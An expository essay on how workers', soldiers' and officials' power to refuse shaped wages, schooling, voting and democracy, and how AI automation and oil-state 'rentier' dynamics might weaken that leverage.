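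If many firms could buy the AI, her offers elsewhere would probably get worse too. If the firm could earn 75 without her and her best offer elsewhere fell to 10, her wage would be 17.5. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, von Knebel (2025) argues that cheap AI labour would make both strikes and threats to join a competitor ineffective. He concedes that some earlier technologies strengthened workers by making them more productive. In the example, a tool that raised output with her to 160, but did not raise what the firm could earn without her, would increase her wage from 40 to 70.

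Workers can also gain leverage by acting together. Suppose a firm earns 1,000 with ten workers and 970 with nine, because the others can cover most of a missing colleague's work. A worker who bargains alone adds 30 and could earn 20 elsewhere, so splitting the difference equally gives a wage of 25. If all ten left, the firm would earn only 400. Together they add 600, or 60 each, so a union that bargained for all of them could get 40 each with the same equal split.

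### Why some strikes hurt more than others

In *Understanding Class* (2015), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished associational power, which workers gain by organising, for example in unions and parties, from structural power, which they have simply because of their place in the economy. According to a review in the journal *International Socialism*, Beverly Silver divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce or employers are short of staff, and workplace bargaining power when a stoppage at their point in the process would halt much other work.

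Coal miners are the classic case of workplace power. Mitchell (2009) points out in *Carbon democracy* that industrial countries had come to depend on coal from a few regions, and that this coal travelled to cities and factories along a small number of railways and canals. Because it passed through so few places, miners, railway workers and dockers could interrupt the supply. Firewood had come from too many places for anyone to do the same.

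From 1881 to 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. Governments took notice of coal strikes. After a wave of them in 1889, the German emperor Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line on social policy and called an international conference on labour standards. On the day the conference opened in March 1890, miners in England and Wales began a strike that grew to 260,000 people.

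The government's reaction is better evidence of miners' power than their high strike rate, because an emperor would have had little reason to worry about a strike that interrupted only mining. Miners also had more to strike about because their work was dangerous. They were unusually free from supervision, working in pairs in separate underground chambers and deciding for themselves where to cut, and many strikes were attempts to defend this independence against mechanisation.

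The coal network also helped strikes spread. In 1873, Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike as a political weapon because he thought workers with enough money and organisation to hold one could overthrow the state without one. Rosa Luxemburg disagreed after watching separate disputes join up across Russia in 1905. Mitchell argues that they joined up because railways and coal had already connected the strikers' workplaces, so a stoppage in one industry quickly affected the others.

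Factory workers later gained similar power from the assembly line. Each step in a car plant depended on the one before, so a small group could stop thousands of others from working, whereas in a textile mill many people did the same task side by side and a few absences made little difference. The British socialist group rs21, summarising Silver, cites the 1936–37 strikes at General Motors, which took place when unemployment was high, the union was weak and the work required little skill. By occupying the plants, the strikers also stopped the company from using replacements at the machines, and General Motors recognised the union in February 1937. New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy* quotes the labour economist John Dunlop, who concluded in 1949 that a strategic position in production is different from skill.

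Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, notes that early observers wrongly expected mass production to destroy unions, because it made craft skills obsolete and brought together workers from many backgrounds. She warns against repeating this mistake with newer methods. Just-in-time production, for example, saves money by keeping few parts in stock, so a strike at one supplier can soon stop a whole chain of factories.

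Employers and governments can respond by making themselves less vulnerable to strikes. Before the First World War, Britain's navy needed high-quality coal that came only from South Wales, where miners were striking. According to Energy Transition's *McJihad* (2017), this dependence was one of Winston Churchill's concerns when he took over the navy and moved it from coal to oil. Oil also made ships faster and easier to refuel. *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (Morris, 2017) presents Mitchell's broader thesis that the shift to oil helped governments keep democratic demands in check.

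A government can weaken a strike by preparing for it, as Britain's did before the General Strike of 1926. In 1925, it paid a nine-month subsidy to avoid a coal strike, and used the time to build up stocks and organise volunteers. The country still needed coal, but could now wait longer for a strike to end. Miners, railway workers, dockers and others stopped work in May 1926, and the unions called off the general strike after nine days. The miners held out for months and then accepted longer hours and lower pay.

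In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas in a dispute over pay and automation. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a raise of roughly 62 percent over six years. The contract they approved in early 2025 bans fully automated equipment until 2030 and protects jobs when ports introduce other new technology. The dockworkers had unusual leverage because cargo already at sea had few other places to go and a presidential election was a month away. But their leverage also depended on the ports still needing them, and a similar strike at a port that could run without dockworkers would achieve much less.

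If a large part of the economy ran on data centres, AI could give the few technicians who maintained them the kind of power that railway workers had. But a company can often switch its software to another data centre in seconds, whereas redirecting a ship may take days. The technicians might also use their power only to raise their own pay.

Silver's history contains a more hopeful pattern for labour, which AI might break. When manufacturers moved production to countries with cheaper workers, such as Spain, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, the new factories put new groups of workers in strategic positions. Those workers built powerful unions, won better pay and helped bring democracy to their countries. A company that moved its work to AI systems would create no comparable workforce elsewhere.

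### When employers responded to need with force

An employer who badly needs workers can offer them more or punish them for refusing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) that most labour through much of history involved force or the threat of it. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021.

The bargaining formula shows how force can raise an employer's profit. Suppose the firm that earns 100 with the worker and 40 without her can punish her for leaving, and the punishment would be as bad for her as losing 40. Leaving is then worth −20 to her instead of 20, and her wage falls from 40 to 20. The firm gains 20, so coercion is profitable if the guards and courts it requires cost less than that.

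Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model adds a reason why an employer may use more force when the work is more valuable:

1. The employer spends money on "guns", which stand for every means of making refusal worse, from armed guards to confiscating identity papers.
2. The worker accepts or refuses. If she refuses, she gets her outside option (whatever she could earn elsewhere) minus the punishment.
3. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. More effort makes success more likely, so the employer gets more effort by paying her when the work succeeds.
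4. An employer who wants a lot of effort will have to make these payments often. Threatening her in advance lets the employer get away with paying less, and this saves more when the payments are frequent.

More productive employers therefore coerce more, and a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, whereas in an ordinary labour market she would usually be better off. Workers with better outside options suffer less coercion, because employers find it less worthwhile to extract high effort from them.

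The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom were more likely where labour was scarce. The Black Death, which killed a large part of Europe's population between 1346 and 1353, seems to provide a test of this claim. According to *Contagious coercion* (2023), Domar linked these deaths to harsher serfdom in eastern Europe, while the historian Robert Brenner objected that similar losses in western Europe came before a decline in coercion.

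Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain how both outcomes are possible. A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages coercion, but it can also improve their options elsewhere, which discourages it. Western European serfs could often find work in towns. In eastern Europe, the fall in population probably did more to raise grain prices than to open up other jobs. The model shows that a labour shortage does not necessarily make workers freer, though it does not prove that this is why the two regions diverged.

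Evidence from nineteenth-century Britain supports the link between demand and coercion. Under the Master and Servant Acts, employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that prosecutions rose when demand for labour rose. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, describes how plantation owners in the British West Indies lobbied after emancipation in 1838 to evict and jail people who farmed land without permission. Former slaves without a plot of their own had fewer alternatives to plantation work.

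Automation could remove one motive for forced labour, since nobody would pay guards to force people to do work that a machine does more cheaply. But people whose work nobody needs may face other dangers.

### People whose land is wanted but not their work

Wright distinguished exploitation from exclusion. In both cases, one group benefits by keeping another from using something valuable, such as land, but exploiters also live off the other group's work. His test is whether the advantaged group would be worse off if the others disappeared. A slave owner would be, but a settler who wanted only the land would not.

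Wright compared European settlers in Southern Africa and North America. Both took land from the people who lived there, but the settlers in Southern Africa then used those people as farm workers and miners, while those in North America generally did not. Wright argued that this made genocide a possible strategy for North American settlers, whereas slave owners and employers need the people they exploit to stay alive. Exploited workers also keep some power because they control how hard they work, and watching them all the time is expensive.

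Being needed for their labour protects people only weakly. Caribbean planters depended on slaves as a group, but many worked individuals to death because they could buy others. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered the extermination of the Herero people in 1904, and tens of thousands died. Theodor Leutwein, the colony's governor, objected that the colony needed their labour, but a shortage of workers would mainly hurt the settlers, and von Trotha wanted a military victory.

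A society can treat people well even if it does not need their work. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who can vote, have working relatives and belong to a group that most people expect to join. Those in power risk less by mistreating people who have lost the leverage of refusing to work, but laws, votes and sympathy may still prevent it.

People whose work is needed have leverage only if they can refuse to do it without ruinous punishment and have something to live on while they hold out. Enough of them must also refuse together to make replacing them difficult, and the loss must fall on whoever makes the decision, or on someone that person has to listen to. AI most directly affects how easily workers can be replaced, but a government could also use it to find and punish those who refuse.

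### Why rulers need officials and soldiers

A ruler cannot personally collect every tax or guard every prison. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie based his sixteenth-century *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* on this point. He wrote that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and relies on those of the people he rules. La Boétie argued that if they stopped supporting the tyrant, he would fall without anyone having to attack him.

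David Hume gave a more precise version in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that because the governed are always stronger than their rulers, rulers depend on people's opinions, such as the belief that those in power have a right to rule. But he added that a sultan might force his unarmed subjects to act against their will, as long as his soldiers followed him willingly. A ruler may therefore need the willing support of only a small part of the population.

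In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a dictator who rules by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by letting one person with a button destroy whomever he pleased. Oil income, by contrast, can replace taxes in a rentier state, but the state still has to pay human guards.

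In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Gene Sharp described practical ways for people to use their rulers' dependence on them. He listed 198 methods of protest and non-cooperation, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate inefficiency by officials. His theory works less well where a government depends on one group and oppresses another. If the oppressed group has no part in running the state or the economy, its refusal to cooperate does the government little harm, unless the group can win over people whom the government does need.

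### What happens when soldiers refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people and were much more likely to succeed if members of the security forces changed sides or refused orders.

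A refusal matters most when many people make it at once, or when the government cannot find someone else to obey. In the Philippines in 1986, soldiers in Manila would not fire on the crowds protecting a group of rebel troops, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In China in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the government removed him and other commanders carried out the order.

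Later researchers have questioned the advantage of nonviolence. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, showed that many supposedly nonviolent uprisings included riots. Alexei Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, argued that the data left out many campaigns and that adding them made nonviolence look less effective. These criticisms do less to weaken the claim that governments depend on their soldiers. A more serious objection to that claim is that soldiers may desert a ruler because they already expect him to fall, which would make their desertion partly a result of the campaign's success.

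Resistance has also become less effective. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Chenoweth attributes this partly to smaller campaigns, better-prepared governments and too much reliance on street demonstrations instead of strikes. The decline came before AI could have replaced many officials or soldiers, so AI replacing them did not cause it.

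The power to refuse orders restrains a government only if enough people are willing to use it, and people often obey terrible orders even when they could refuse. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that was ordered in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel able to take part. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to shoot eventually avoided doing so. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

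### How front-line officials change policy

Officials can weaken a policy without openly refusing to carry it out. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers effectively make policy through their daily decisions. They have more cases than they can handle properly and their rules cannot cover every situation, so they have to decide whom to help first, which offence to ignore and when to accept an excuse. Their supervisors see little of what they do.

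A border officer's decision helped to open the Berlin Wall. On 9 November 1989, after a confused official announcement about travel, a growing crowd at Bornholmer Strasse demanded to cross. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge, could not get clear orders from his superiors and eventually opened the gate. A machine instructed to admit only people with valid papers would presumably have kept it shut.

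But guards on the same border had also shot people who tried to cross. In the American South before 1965, registrars used their discretion over literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Software that marked every test by the same standard would have treated Black applicants more fairly, though it would still have kept out people whom the state had denied a decent education. Officials can use discretion to soften a cruel rule or to apply a fair rule unfairly, and it is hard to say which has been more common.

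### What automated security forces would change

Suppose only one soldier in twenty would fire on a peaceful crowd. An army of 200,000 would contain 10,000 willing soldiers, far too few for an operation that needs 50,000. If autonomous weapons allowed 500 people to carry out the same operation, the government would have twenty times as many willing soldiers as it needed.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government cannot badly mistreat the forces or the part of the population they come from, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints.

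Surveillance has also required many people. In 1989, the East German secret police employed about 91,000 people, roughly one for every 180 residents, and used well over 100,000 informers. Any of them might overlook a report or warn a friend. AI systems could let a government read far more messages with a much smaller staff, and help it arrest organisers before a protest began. Many people who would have joined a large protest might then never learn that others agreed with them.

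In civil administration, the loss of human discretion would be less dramatic but would affect more people. Today, an order to stop a group's benefits might pass through hundreds of offices, where some staff would delay it, ask for a legal opinion or tell a journalist. Software could apply it everywhere within minutes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that automated government could also reduce petty corruption and crime and improve services, so citizens might welcome it even as they lost influence.

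Some power to refuse would move to the people who build and maintain the machines. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. AI engineers were scarce enough to influence their employer, but they couldn't stop the project, which the Pentagon continued with other companies. They would have even less leverage if AI systems could do most of the engineering.

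### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could build AI systems that refuse some orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that military robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because robots do not act out of fear or revenge and can hold their fire even at the risk of being destroyed. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them to break it, and considers this especially important for agents that work for governments. A police system built this way would refuse an order to arrest a judge for ruling against the president.

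An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a stronger safeguard than human conscience, because every copy would refuse, whereas few of the men at Józefów stepped forward. But a flaw in the model could also make every copy obey. Soldiers differ, so a bad order given to them usually meets at least some resistance.

It can also be hard to establish what the law requires. Courts may take months to decide whether an emergency decree is valid, while a weapon may have to act within seconds. A government that controls the legislature could make persecution legal, and a law-abiding machine would then carry it out. Some human officials would still refuse, as some have refused to enforce unjust laws in the past.

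The greatest difficulty is that whoever controls a machine may be able to change what it refuses to do. A government can threaten or dismiss a stubborn general, but it cannot change the general's values and copy them to the whole army. To stop a government from doing this with AI, a country could require a court and a legislative committee to approve any change to the systems its security forces use, and let outside inspectors test them. These checks would work only if the government could not install an unapproved version. If it did, a judge could order it to restore the old one, but someone would need the power to enforce that order.

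## Whether the need for workers and soldiers produced schooling and the vote

A court that tried to restrain a government's machines would need public support, and voting is one of the main ways the public can give it. In most countries, ordinary people have had the vote for only about a century. One explanation is that governments and employers had come to need them as soldiers and capable workers. Many scholars explain mass schooling the same way. If these explanations are right, both schooling and the vote could lose an important support once machines do the fighting and the complex work.

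### Schools for industry

Industrialists backed public schools because educated workers made their machines more profitable, according to Galor and Moav (2006), in *Das Human-Kapital*. Their model uses this production function:

output = technology × capitalᵃ × skills¹⁻ᵃ

Suppose a is one third and output is 100, so the owners of capital receive 33 and workers 67. If schooling doubled the workforce's skills, output would rise to 159 and the owners' income to 53. The owners would therefore gain even if they paid for all the schools, as long as the schools cost less than about 20.

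Poor families could not borrow to educate their children, and individual firms had little reason to pay for it. James Kitson, an ironmaster from Leeds, told a parliamentary inquiry in 1867–68 that if manufacturers set up schools, others would reap the benefit. Industrialists also had a reason to want schools for everyone, because the first few years of education add more to a person's skills than the same number of years later.

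The timing in England fits this account fairly well. In 1841, less than 5 percent of male workers had jobs that strictly required literacy. British manufacturers did badly at the Paris Exhibition of 1867, and one juror blamed better industrial education in other countries. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870 and 74 percent in 1900. Parliament passed the main Education Act in 1870, 14 years before working-class men became the majority of voters in most industrial counties, so their votes are unlikely to explain the Act.

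Galor and Moav also studied how 455 members of Parliament voted on the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it, even after allowing for local income and religion. Also allowing for party reduced the estimated effect by almost 40 percent and left it only marginally significant. But skill-intensive counties also elected more Conservatives, so this adjustment may have removed part of a real effect. A bigger weakness is that the votes do not show who in those counties wanted the schools, and skilled workers had good reasons to want them too.

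If this account is right, employers would lose interest in schools as machines became more capable. Suppose machines supplied 99 percent of the skills in the example. Doubling people's skills would then raise output by only about 0.7 percent, and almost all of the gain would go to the workers. Owners would have no financial reason to pay for schooling, although parents might still want it and vote for it.

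### Schools for obedience

Many governments set up schools before industry needed them. Frederick II of Prussia made primary education compulsory in the countryside in 1763, but worried that children who learned too much would leave for the cities to become clerks. England, which industrialised first, was behind much of Europe in schooling.

Paglayan (2021), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education*, used data on 109 countries from 1820 to 2010 to test whether democracy was another explanation for mass schooling. In Europe and Latin America, central governments became involved in primary education an average of 107 years before their countries became democratic. Across all the countries that became democratic, about 70 percent of children were already in primary school just before the change.

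Paglayan finds no overall effect of democracy on school enrolment when comparing countries that became democratic with those that stayed undemocratic over the same years. Enrolment was about 30 percentage points higher after countries became democratic than before, but it was rising almost everywhere. Democracy did seem to expand primary schooling where most children had been out of school, but only about a quarter of new democracies were in that position.

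These results make the vote an unlikely main cause of mass primary schooling. The need for workers could still be a cause, since an autocrat can want a skilled workforce too. Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that many autocrats instead wanted schools to teach children to accept authority. If so, we would expect them to have built more schools after a rebellion frightened them.

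Paglayan tested whether civil wars led governments to expand schooling, using enrolment data from 40 European and Latin American countries, 12 of which had a civil war under an undemocratic government. Within 20 years of the war, enrolment in those 12 was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in other countries. Only about 20 percent of children had been in school before the wars, so this was a large increase. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in the provinces that had rebelled, which looks more like an attempt to prevent another revolt than a plan for industry.

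Twelve wars is a small sample, and another change at about the same time could have raised enrolment. Still, the evidence for obedience as an early motive for schooling is stronger than the evidence for industry. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social control and military strength drove the first school systems, and claim only that industry drove the later expansion, so both accounts could be right about different periods.

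A government that used schools to prevent rebellion would still have a reason to run them if nobody needed workers. It might lose that reason if surveillance and automated police made rebellion hopeless. Even if it kept the schools, they might not teach much. Paglayan found almost no correlation across countries between how many years young people spend in school and how many students are competent at mathematics.

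### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Before railways, an army had to take most of its food from the land around it, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition for a country to put a tenth of its population in uniform. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tested how much railways affected army size, using data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000.

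They found that armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and smaller after about 1970, as missiles became more precise. They found no significant increase in army size after the French Revolution of 1789, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army. Countries with more railway track also mobilised more people. Preparation for war probably doesn't explain this link, because governments mostly took control of existing lines rather than building new ones. The evidence on missiles is weaker because countries might have bought missiles because they wanted smaller armies.

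In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), Scheve and Stasavage argue that when states forced poor men to risk their lives in mass armies, people demanded that the rich make a comparable sacrifice by paying more tax. Their *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) examined inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, in 19 countries according to Good Authority. It found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes, but little evidence that extending the vote did. According to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about top income tax rates, counting wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served.

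Being needed as workers or soldiers did not always give people enough power to win concessions. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase.

Taxes on the rich fell as mass armies disappeared. The top rate of American income tax was 94 percent at the end of the Second World War, 70 percent in the 1970s and 28 percent by 1988, and is now 37 percent. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book of that name, describes how support for high taxes weakened as memories of the wars faded. The timing is consistent with the idea that mass armies helped sustain high taxes, but governments also cut top rates because capital had become more mobile and many economists had turned against high taxes.

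The link between military service and the vote is less consistent. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. But it excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells for the war. French women also worked through the First World War but did not get the vote until 1944, whereas New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war.

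Voting rights also outlasted high taxes. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973 but kept the voting age at 18. Britain and France also ended conscription without taking the vote from anyone. If autonomous weapons replaced most of the remaining soldiers, this history suggests that the case for taxing the rich would weaken before voting rights did.

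### The vote as a way to prevent revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites shared power because they were afraid of revolution. Their model works as follows:

1. A rich minority controls the government and sets taxes. The poor majority can threaten a revolution only now and then, for example during a slump or after a lost war.
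2. When a threat arises, the rich can offer to share some of their income. But the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep sharing once the threat has passed.
3. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves in later years.
4. The rich agree to this if a revolution would cost them more.

Suppose a poor family gets 10 a year if the rich share nothing, 16 if they share, and 13 after a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth. If the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of five, and the rich share only in those years, the family averages 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.2 a year. A patient family would do better to revolt and get 13. The vote would give it 16 every year, so it would accept the vote instead of revolting.

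If the poor could threaten a revolution in four years out of five, the family would average 14.8 without the vote and would not revolt. A constant threat can therefore win people benefits without political rights. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, created a welfare state before it became fully democratic.

The British prime minister Earl Grey gave a similar reason for reform in 1831, saying he wanted to prevent the necessity of revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in 2014, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat, and found that European governments were more likely to extend the vote after such revolutions. This is good evidence because a revolution next door can frighten a government even when its own economy hasn't changed.

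The theory explains votes for women less well, since few governments feared that women would overthrow them. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a different explanation for widening the vote in 2004. As Galor and Moav summarise it, a wider vote could benefit much of the elite, because politicians who had to win over more people would spend less on favours and more on public services.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share because they fear revolt, not because they need anybody's work, so the effect of AI would depend on whether people could still threaten one. Losing their wages would give people more reason to revolt, but automated security forces could make success impossible. The rich would then have no reason to share anything, and the family in the example would get 10 every year, or less if most of that 10 had been wages. Acemoglu and Robinson later added that the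 rich may overthrow a democracy if they would lose less from a coup than from the taxes voters impose. Machines that replaced soldiers could also reduce those losses from a coup.

### When semi-skilled workers became valuable

*The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) argues that the spread of the vote depended on which kind of worker made capital more productive. Early factories broke craft work into simple steps that unskilled people could do. Pay stayed low while profits rose, and labour's share of British income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845. Property owners opposed votes for everyone because they expected a poor majority to take their wealth.

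Electric motors and assembly lines created a need in the early twentieth century for factory workers who could read instructions and repair machines, while large companies needed clerks and managers. Pay rose across the middle of the workforce. In England and Wales, the richest tenth's share of income fell from nearly 50 percent in 1914 to less than 30 percent in the late 1960s. Workers who were doing well had less reason to demand drastic redistribution, so the rich had less to fear from elections. Employers also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools and health care.

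Boix compared countries from 1900 to 2017 and found that democracy was more common in richer and more equal ones, even after accounting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. But this pattern does not show that demand for semi-skilled workers made countries democratic, and some of the history fits that explanation poorly. France gave all men the vote in 1848, long before the assembly line. The number of democracies fell from 28 after the First World War to 13 in 1940, just as mass production was spreading. Politics mattered as well as technology. Boix notes that most European economies had much the same industrial structure in the late 1940s as in the 1920s, and he attributes part of democracy's later stability to agreements between employers and workers.

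If AI replaced most workers, the shared interest that Boix describes would weaken. A company with few employees gains little from a healthy, educated population, so it may oppose the taxes that pay for one. Voters without jobs would have more reason to demand large transfers. Boix expects economic growth to soften this conflict, because very rich people lose little by giving up some of their income. Poorer countries would be in more danger, since automation could move factories back to rich countries and leave poorer ones with less growth to share.

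### Whether democracy would outlast the need for workers

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has asked whether democracy is a temporary product of industrial conditions. Democracy was rare for most of the 5,000 years in which states have existed, and spread widely only in the past 200. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could easily divide up an estate. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Garfinkel worries that automation would remove the advantages that industrialisation gave to democracy, and thinks democracy will more likely than not decline in the long run.

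The long history of dictatorship is weak evidence by itself. Nearly all of it comes from poor farming societies where most people could not read, and automation would not bring those conditions back. The argument about elites' incentives is stronger because automation would change those incentives.

Democracy could also be in danger while most people still have jobs. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more political influence and making everyone else more discontented, and a weakened democracy then does less to reduce inequality. Consistent with the first step, Boix reports that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012.

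This danger is separate from the loss of leverage and has different remedies. Generous payments to everyone could greatly reduce inequality without restoring people's leverage. Even workers who could still strike might be unable to stop a few AI owners from buying political influence.

Inequality had been rising in many rich democracies since the 1980s, yet Boix found little evidence by 2023 that any had stopped being democratic. High unemployment does not always destroy democracies either. In Germany it was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power, as Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. In Greece it reached about 27 percent in 2013. Greeks lost trust in their political institutions but still chose their governments in free elections. Greek democracy was nearly 40 years old by then, whereas Germany's was only 14 when Hitler took power.

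Institutions survive partly because they create people who can defend them. Voters can punish a party that tries to take away their vote, and elected politicians have a reason to help when a new technology harms many voters. Boix expects politicians to respond to AI with retraining, transfers or restrictions on the technology. Institutions also persist out of habit. Paglayan notes that curricula and teacher training from undemocratic periods sometimes lasted for decades after a country became democratic.

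But groups have lost the vote before. Black men in the American South gained it after the Civil War, in which about 180,000 Black soldiers had fought for the Union. Southern states took it away through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests after the federal government stopped protecting it. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still needed Black workers throughout this time, and the constitutional amendment that guaranteed the vote remained in force, but neither was enough to protect it.

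It is encouraging that voting rights survived the end of conscription, but this only partly tests whether they depend on the state's need for its citizens. Countries that no longer needed mass armies still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes. Their experience doesn't show how long voting rights would last under a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes.

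## What oil states suggest about governments that do not need their citizens' work

Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest existing examples of governments that need neither their citizens' work nor their taxes. Kuwait's rulers can fund the state by selling oil abroad, even if most Kuwaitis produce nothing worth taxing. Political scientists have studied such countries for decades, and some writers on AI now use them to predict what governments would do with income from machines.

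### The argument called the intelligence curse

In December 2024, Rudolf Laine published *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, an essay arguing that AI able to replace labour would give society less reason to care about people and entrench whoever already had power. Luke Drago, in *The Intelligence Curse*, then gave the idea its name and compared it with the troubles of oil states. The two expanded it into a series of essays, also called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Their argument has four steps:

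1. Governments and companies invest in people for two reasons. People earn them money, and people can threaten their hold on power, by voting or rebelling.
2. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, the money will come from AI.
3. Schools, salaries and unemployment benefits will then bring no financial return to whoever pays for them.
4. Governments and companies will stop paying for them, and most people will be unable to support themselves.

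AI income directly removes only the first of the two reasons in step 1. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes might still lose an election or face a revolt. The conclusion therefore holds only if citizens also lose the power to vote the government out or revolt.

The argument also applies to work that customers want a person to do. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but Drago and Laine point out that this preference doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Revenue sources would be a good measure of how much a government relies on its citizens' work, but not of how it treats them, since few countries treat their citizens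 better than Norway does.

### How oil income can change a government

A rent, in economics, is income above what it takes to keep something in production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the rent is $60. The term "rentier state" got its current meaning in 1970, when Hussein Mahdavy defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi added that the government must receive the rent directly, and that only a few people take part in producing it while the rest distribute or spend it. A country that exports coffee would not qualify, because coffee employs many farmers and the money goes to them first.

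Oil income could protect a government from its people in two main ways. The first is by reducing the need for taxes, which people can bargain over. Giacomo Luciani argued that a government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and that they will then demand less of a say. Ross (2001) recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, demands for representation grew in the 1980s when foreign aid and money from Jordanians working abroad declined. John Waterbury doubted the argument because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

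Governments can also use oil money to buy loyalty or pay for repression. Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped sustain one-party rule by funding popular spending. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s paid for a larger army and a special presidential guard.

Ross also considers another possible explanation, which depends less on the government's budget. In most countries that grow rich, people become better educated and move into specialised jobs, which gives them more bargaining power against elites. A country can grow rich on oil without these changes. Of the explanations, this is the closest to what AI might do, because it depends on whether the economy needs people's skills.

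### Whether oil keeps countries undemocratic

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, relative to GDP, with how democratic it was five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. After controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and earlier level of democracy, he estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Angola lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

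Oil lowered democracy scores more in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, which fits Beblawi's definition. The evidence that taxes explain oil's effect was weaker. Countries that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared within two or three years.

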